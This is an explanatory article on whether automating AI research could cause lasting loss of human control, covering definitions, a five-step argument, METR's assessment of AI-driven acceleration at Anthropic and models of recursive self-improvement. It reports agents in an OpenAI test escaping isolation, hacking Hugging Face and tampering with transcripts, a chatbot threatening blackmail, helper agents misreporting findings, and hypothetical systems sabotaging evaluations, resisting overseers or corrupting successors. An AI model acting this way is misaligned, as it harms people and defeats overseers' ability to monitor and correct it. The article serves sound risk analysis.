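# Loss of control through automated AI research: the arguments and the objections

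## What the worry is, and the steps of the argument

Loss of control through automated AI research is a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of designing and training their successors, progress becomes too fast for people to supervise, and some of the resulting systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them. The idea is about sixty years old, but it became a practical concern once AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that develop them and companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had made automating the rest of the work a stated goal.

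Experts disagree unusually widely about loss of control. Some find it implausible and others think it could end in human extinction, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The report traces this disagreement to narrower ones about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. So it helps to examine the argument in parts, starting with its vocabulary.

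### What the terms mean

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of designing, coding, testing and training new AI systems. How much of it a company has automated depends a good deal on which work one counts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, separates three kinds of work: carrying out the research (writing code, filtering training data), reviewing what AI systems have done, and deciding which questions to pursue or whether to release a model. A company can hand over nearly all the coding to AI systems while people still make every decision. On the report's account, the handover is complete only when AI systems have both the ability and the authority to do all three kinds of work without people.

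Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from people doing almost all the work to people doing none, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios, applies it only to the far end of that range, where a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. This can be called "full" recursive self-improvement.

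Neither sense requires a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a research operation made up of AI agents, engineers, automated tests and data centres qualifies, so long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise takes "self" to describe structure, and lists routes to improvement besides better code and designs, such as better data or a division of labour among many specialised agents.

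An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and Microsoft. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, sets it at exponential growth (steady doubling), whereas Ord concentrates in his mathematical work on growth that eventually overtakes every exponential.

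Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, do not specify a speed, but they distinguish a one-off jump in the pace of progress from continuing acceleration, which matters more than the exact number. When AI replaces human researchers, progress may jump to a faster pace and then stay there or slow down again. It keeps accelerating only if each advance arrives sooner than the one before. They would count a large enough one-off jump as an explosion, but the classic argument needs the acceleration to continue.

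Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues also count conflicts with users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a system that does exactly what its developer wants can still be misaligned if it harms everybody else. A system can also be misaligned without anyone having lost control of it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. Nobody had intended that output, but there was no danger of people being unable to switch the chatbot off.

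### Trouble that people can stop, and loss that they cannot reverse

Bengio and colleagues count a situation as loss of control only if one or more general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that deletes the wrong files or lies about having finished a task does not meet the second condition as long as somebody can shut it down.

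The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows that AI agents can misbehave seriously without escaping human control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 agents, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with transcripts of their activity. According to a Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE, OpenAI did not notice until well afterwards. It could still contain the agents once it had noticed.

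Incidents like this are hard to classify with only two categories. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Apollo Research report, therefore places events on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). It uses these scales to distinguish three degrees of loss of control, but does not claim that the boundaries between them are exact.

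- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it, though perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to the extinction of humanity.

Pistillo and colleagues count a series of incidents in 2026 as the first real cases of the bounded kind. That seems a generous reading of "great damage", and when a headline uses the phrase "loss of control", it helps to check which degree the writer means. Legal usage is even looser. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be lasting.

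The argument about automated research concerns lasting loss of control, which is defined more by its persistence than by the number of deaths. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that humanity could lose control irreversibly and still survive, marginalised and with no means of steering the world.

### From Good's "docile" machine to a company target

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described an "explosion" that would begin once people used a good enough machine to design a better one. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

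The most widely quoted version came a few years later, in a paper usually dated 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

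The whole question of safety depends on that proviso, which is easy to overlook. Davidson and colleagues end their quotation of the passage just before it. Good also doesn't explain why a machine that can design a better machine would start a runaway process, when each round of improvement might be harder than the last. But he assumes more than he needs to, since his machine beats people at everything, while the present-day worry requires only that AI systems become good at AI research.

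*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the idea's later history. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge popularised the related idea of a technological "singularity" and named human extinction among its possible consequences. The astronomer Martin Rees placed him at the edge of the visionary fringe. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to build a safe superintelligence. Ord credits him with coining the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Yudkowsky meant improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its skill at some task. He expected the first such system to be able to gain nearly absolute physical power, so the outcome would depend on whether it was "Friendly". The institute later shifted its focus from building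 such systems to the dangers they would pose. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a general audience, gave reasons to think that machines would not be docile by default. His orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. His other main idea, instrumental convergence, builds on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and holds that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources. Bostrom's example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible,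 which has a reason to resist its overseers because their interference would mean fewer paperclips.

For a long time no machine could contribute much to its own development, and the debate stayed theoretical. Automated research had long been a "holy grail" at OpenAI and similar companies, according to The Information. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of building "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) reported. His colleague Jakub Pachocki gave an intermediate goal of a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026.

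When that month came, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had met the intern goal, and that the system could, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Descriptions of the later target differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Pachocki promised a fully autonomous researcher, while in its September 2026 statement OpenAI promises one that works under human supervision. Much of the argument below concerns whether that supervision would have any real effect.

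### The argument in five steps

1. *AI systems do most AI research.* The work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff go about it, so Chan and colleagues think that automation may well reach it before most other jobs. Doubters deny that writing code and running experiments to order adds up to research, which also takes judgement about what is worth trying.

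2. *Progress therefore speeds up, and keeps speeding up.* More capable AI systems amount to a larger, faster research workforce, and that workforce produces still more capable systems. Sceptics of this step think the loop too weak to overcome the obstacles: ideas that get harder to find, scarce computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and experiments that simply take time.

3. *Human supervision falls behind.* AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to the stopping distance of a car, where perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to react. People need time to notice a fault, understand it and choose a response. The usual reply is that supervision need not run at human speed, because AI can accelerate the detection of problems as well as their creation.

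4. *Some systems are misaligned, and the fault goes unnoticed or is passed on.* An AI system that trains and tests its successor holds an insider's position, from which it could corrupt training data or sabotage an evaluation. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the fault and is more capable than the last. Critics expect testing and monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it can spread in this way.

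5. *Such systems gain power that people cannot take back.* They would have to carry out long plans, conceal what they were doing and defeat attempts to regain control. What doubters reject here is that AI systems will ever have that combination of abilities, together with the access to use it.

### Why the steps are separate claims

The five steps are separate claims, and several of them can be true while adjacent ones are false. Narrative scenarios such as *AI 2027* present them as one continuous story, which can make each step seem to lead automatically to the next.

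The first step could hold without the second. AI could do nearly all AI research and still deliver only a single jump in pace, after which progress slowed again because the feedback was too weak. Even if there were no software explosion, either of two further loops described by Davidson and colleagues could start later and restore the acceleration. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. An explosion driven by these loops would probably be less sudden and give supervisors longer to react, since training a new leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years.

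Explosive progress could also be dangerous because of who controls the AI systems, even if every system did what its developers intended. Years of advances would still arrive in months, and whoever owned the chips and the algorithms would get them first. Chan and colleagues count this as a danger in its own right. The checks between and within states, companies and branches of government work only while no party can vastly outthink the others, and a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

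Control can also be lost without an explosion. Pistillo and colleagues say the risks they describe "do not hinge" on one, because misaligned agents could already exploit their place inside a company at the present rate of progress. People might also give control away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a scenario in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Bengio and colleagues mention a slower, "passive" loss, in which societies come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens, but they distinguish it from the active kind that their chapter on loss of control examines.

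Multiplying the chances of the five steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, gives the chance of losing control by this particular route. The total chance of losing control is higher because it includes other routes. Similarly, rejecting step 2 removes an important reason for believing steps 3 to 5 but does not refute them.

Ord describes four ways rapid self-improvement would add to the danger. It would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between one model and the next would take away the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A single unaligned system might get the opportunity to corrupt all its successors. And a developer a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much wider lead in capability than it would today, which makes it more likely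 that one developer, or its AI, ends up with everything.

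## How much of AI research is already automated

The first step of the argument, that AI systems do most AI research, has partly happened at Anthropic. The company publishes figures on how far this has gone, which vary a great deal depending on what is measured. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

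Both numbers could be right, because one person's productivity and a whole company's progress are different things. It helps to keep four measures apart:

- The share of code is the proportion of a company's new software that AI systems write. It leaves out who decided what the software should do and whether it was worth writing.
- The share of research led by AI is the proportion of the work in which an AI system takes the lead and people supervise. Somebody has to judge who was leading.
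- Self-reported productivity is researchers' own estimate of how much more they get done with AI than they would without it.
- Speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period. It comes closest to what the argument needs, but it picks up every cause of faster progress, including causes that have nothing to do with AI.

### Code, experiments and whole projects

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, according to the company's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, reports that it was above 90% by November 2026.

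The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores quality. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would presumably never have given anyone four years to do it, so counting those years as saved would be misleading.

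Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. On that assumption, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in all of his economic models. The result depends heavily on the assumption, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about code quality either, though many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

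Claude can also run experiments, and does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal.

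In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Luisa Rodriguez, who discusses the figure in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this as work that Claude does from end to end while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much AI had contributed. The increase over those six months is probably too large for rating errors alone to explain, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

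OpenAI has published less that outsiders can examine. Nobody outside the company has confirmed its "research intern" claim, and METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic. In July OpenAI had advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card, the technical document that accompanied the release, does not mention this help. In November The Indian Express quoted OpenAI as saying it was "making strong progress" towards its automated researcher, without a figure.

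### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff say AI has made them much more productive. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found the claim plausible. By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times on average in informal Slack polls. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

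Even the fourfold claim is remarkable if taken literally. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers one way to make it precise. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them but having technical staff who work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Respondents who say "four times" may well be thinking of the parts of the job that AI helps with most.

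Software developers also misjudged their own speed in a randomised trial by METR (2025). Tasks took them 19% longer with AI tools than without, yet they believed that AI was making them faster. METR also gave an AI agent a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, so passing the tests did not show that the code was good enough to use.

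METR describes this trial as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, so it isn't good evidence that AI slows developers down today. But the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, even though they were doing their ordinary work. Experienced users' confident reports about how AI affects their speed are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

METR has since found larger reported gains but remains cautious about them. In May 2026 it published a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent said AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value, which is reasonable because work done three times as fast is not necessarily three times as useful. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents said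 AI tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

The survey did not repeat the trial, so it can't show whether people have become better judges of their own speed. Respondents reported a gain for March 2025, around the time when the developers in the trial were slower with AI than without it. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups were different people doing different work, but METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey that month, it concluded that the survey provided little evidence of the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. METR was more critical of the 12-fold figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that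 METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain does not carry over in full to a company with other constraints.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders need a company's internal data to learn how fast it is progressing, and AI companies rarely share that data. Anthropic gave METR access to a good deal of its data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR staff examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, records of code and of spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI systems had done autonomously. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

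The clearest public result comes from Anthropic's capabilities index (AECI), its version of an index published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, between July and October. The company had published an estimate of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer unreleased models. METR also repeated the analysis using other statistical methods, using different sets of benchmarks and leaving out some models. Almost every version still gave roughly a doubling,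 according to Rodriguez.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index might suggest. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It makes sense that this range is wider than the confidence interval, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in the trend and not whether the index measures what people care about. AP reporters Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the team also disagreed among themselves.

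The cause of the acceleration is harder to identify than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute, the obvious candidate, grew no faster than it had in earlier years. More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part then, but these causes don't easily explain why the faster pace has lasted. Rodriguez adds that the change began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

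METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the causes simply add together and Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, everything other than AI accounts for 20% of the gain, so without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. But the 80% is a subjective and very uncertain estimate, and nobody has tested it by taking Claude away from half the company.

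AI produces this gain mainly by assisting people. In an interview that Rodriguez quotes, one Anthropic researcher described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A person still thinks of the ideas, or at least picks the winners, but can test many more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions fully on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers did report "signs of life", in the words of an AP story on KSL, and METR expects autonomous work to play a larger role soon.

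METR also looked for anything that might soon stop progress. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments. This is probably the most important finding for the rest of the argument, but METR is not confident in it. METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived, which is a good reason to think it could change again.

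### How the estimate could be wrong

METR gives several reasons why the 1.9 could be too high. Some of the acceleration may come from improvements in Anthropic's research that have nothing to do with AI, in which case the speed-up would be real but AI would have contributed less to it. The index relies on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison.

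The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, so an average over the year since October 2025 would understate the current pace. AI systems may also speed up progress further as they take over more research tasks. METR also has evidence that the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact. Rodriguez mentions mathematics, where scores have not accelerated much even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

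Toby Ord made the strongest outside criticism that Rodriguez found. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. The jump steepens a single straight line fitted to the scores after October 2025, but if the fit accounts for the jump separately, the line rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

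METR's finding about computing power does not entirely answer this. Compute can arrive in large steps without changing its long-run growth rate, and a step in the middle of a year would steepen that year's trend. More data from after the jump should help to separate the two readings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concedes that one could argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos with no other change in pace. He thinks the scores of the newer internal models rule that out. They do not obviously rule out Ord's version, in which the pace also rose, but by a smaller amount.

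The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but this is the reply that outsiders are least able to check. Ord's 1.4 is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so a reader who gives little weight to the redacted evidence could accept his estimate without thinking METR was mistaken.

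Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones. According to Rodriguez, METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Either explanation would limit what one can infer about the industry, because a company that is catching up can improve quickly without the best models improving any faster. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result and ended up convinced by it.

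The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gets harder as it advances and needs more and more computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and now says he was seriously wrong. That they changed their minds is some evidence that the report is hard to dismiss, though they were reacting to the same redacted document as everyone else.

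### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing material includes estimates of how much training had accelerated, forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms.

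The public evidence supports some conclusions much better than others. Readers can examine the trend in the index and argue about how to fit it, as Ord did, but they have far less evidence for the 80% figure or the claim that no bottleneck is near. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR's own access was also limited, since the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data.

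Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

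METR does not take payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited the assessment while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A doubling also has consequences for the company because its safety policy sets a threshold at that degree of acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report.

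### Research without a person in charge

METR describes a company in which people direct the research and AI makes them faster. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues directly tested the separate question of whether AI can do research without people. They were dissatisfied with the two usual methods. Most benchmarks give an agent a fixed score to improve, which excludes research where nobody knows in advance what success would look like. The other method is to submit AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but reviewers are overworked and inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

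Their own method, which they call a shadow evaluation, starts from a good paper that is not yet public. An agent receives the paper's central question without the answer, which it cannot look up. It does the research and writes its own paper. The original authors, who have spent months on the same problem, then review that paper as they would a conference submission.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other concerned detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. For each paper's research question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. It could delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for comments.

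The original authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Yet the agents had managed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

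The agents went wrong in the choices they made between experiments. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried several ways of detecting the change in data, found that none worked, and then argued that the model's internal workings held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

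More feedback didn't help. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. The main agents were careful about results, though, and caught all five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported findings.

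Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, or to tell whether they would do better in another field. They do show that an agent can be capable of all the engineering a project needs and still do the project badly. The particular software seems unlikely to have caused the failures, since most of them recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. That agent did find some real-world data, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

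There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's best model at the time. The team could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and METR's assessment includes internal models more capable than any the public has seen.

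These findings are compatible with METR's. Kirgis and colleagues handed over an entire project to agents, including deciding what to try and when to give up, while Anthropic's researchers mostly make those decisions themselves. A company could double its pace with agents that would fail a shadow evaluation, as long as its own people keep choosing the directions. It could not hand over all its research to such agents, so the result is much stronger evidence against full automation in mid-2026 than against a speed-up.

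How much this matters depends on how much of AI development is open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Anthropic thinks not much of it is. It argues that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could achieve, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents the kind of target that the shadow evaluations lacked. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the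 size that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving as well. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers took a wrong turn in a session with Claude, showed the earlier part of the session to various models and asked each what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the models' answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the choice of Opus 4.5, from November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time. Because the researcher had gone wrong in every case, Anthropic does not present this as a fair contest between Claude and its staff. The comparison between models is more informative and suggests progress on small decisions within a session. The test did not include larger decisions, such as choosing a research question or abandoning one after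 several days.

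## Whether automated research would keep speeding itself up

The doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic could be a one-off jump or the start of continuing acceleration, and one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell which. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a formal model that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself. Feedback can also become self-amplifying before anyone can see an acceleration.

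A one-off speed-up is easier to estimate than a continuing acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd starts from Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because research also needs computing power, Todd reckons that overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. If AI never became any more helpful than that, progress would stay at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. For progress to keep accelerating, the better AI systems from faster research have to speed up the next round by more than it slows down as improvements get harder to find.

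Some arguments for an intelligence explosion support only an initial jump in research speed. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed and can work around the clock. An automated researcher would therefore do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. This is a good reason to expect a large jump when AI takes over the research, but not to expect research to keep speeding up after that.

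### A model of the feedback

The usual way to make this precise is a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how efficiently it turns computing power into capability, and let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of S is proportional to R^λ · S^(−β)

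The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. Nathan Lambert expects a good deal of duplication from AI researchers, and argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that it increases as a company puts more agents on a problem. The other exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the software's efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

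While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy equipment. Under full automation, R grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1 and slows if they are below 1. If r is exactly 1, software efficiency doubles at regular intervals.

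Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, so the first four take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. If r is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, so the first three take 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 26 months when r is 1.5 and nearly 27 years when r is 0.7.

The accelerating series can't continue forever, because software has physical limits. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would otherwise fit into about 29 months, making the software infinitely good. Davidson and colleagues guess, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient, which allows about 40 doublings.

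Training time becomes an obstacle much sooner. A new model can help build its successor only once it exists, and training one now takes about three months, while the fifth doubling in the series would take only 2.4 months. Ord shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each round of the loop takes falls towards zero. He also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than steady doubling but remains finite at every date.

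This rules out the end of the series but not the early part, which is what matters for human supervision. Some improvements can be made after a model's main training and tested within a day. Davidson and colleagues think it is at least conceivable that effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years.

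### Estimates of r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the hypothesis that AI systems able to handle the whole development cycle would set off a runaway loop. In the model above, this happens only if r exceeds 1. Nobody can yet observe r under full automation, so researchers infer it from history. When software improves at a steady rate, r is roughly that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

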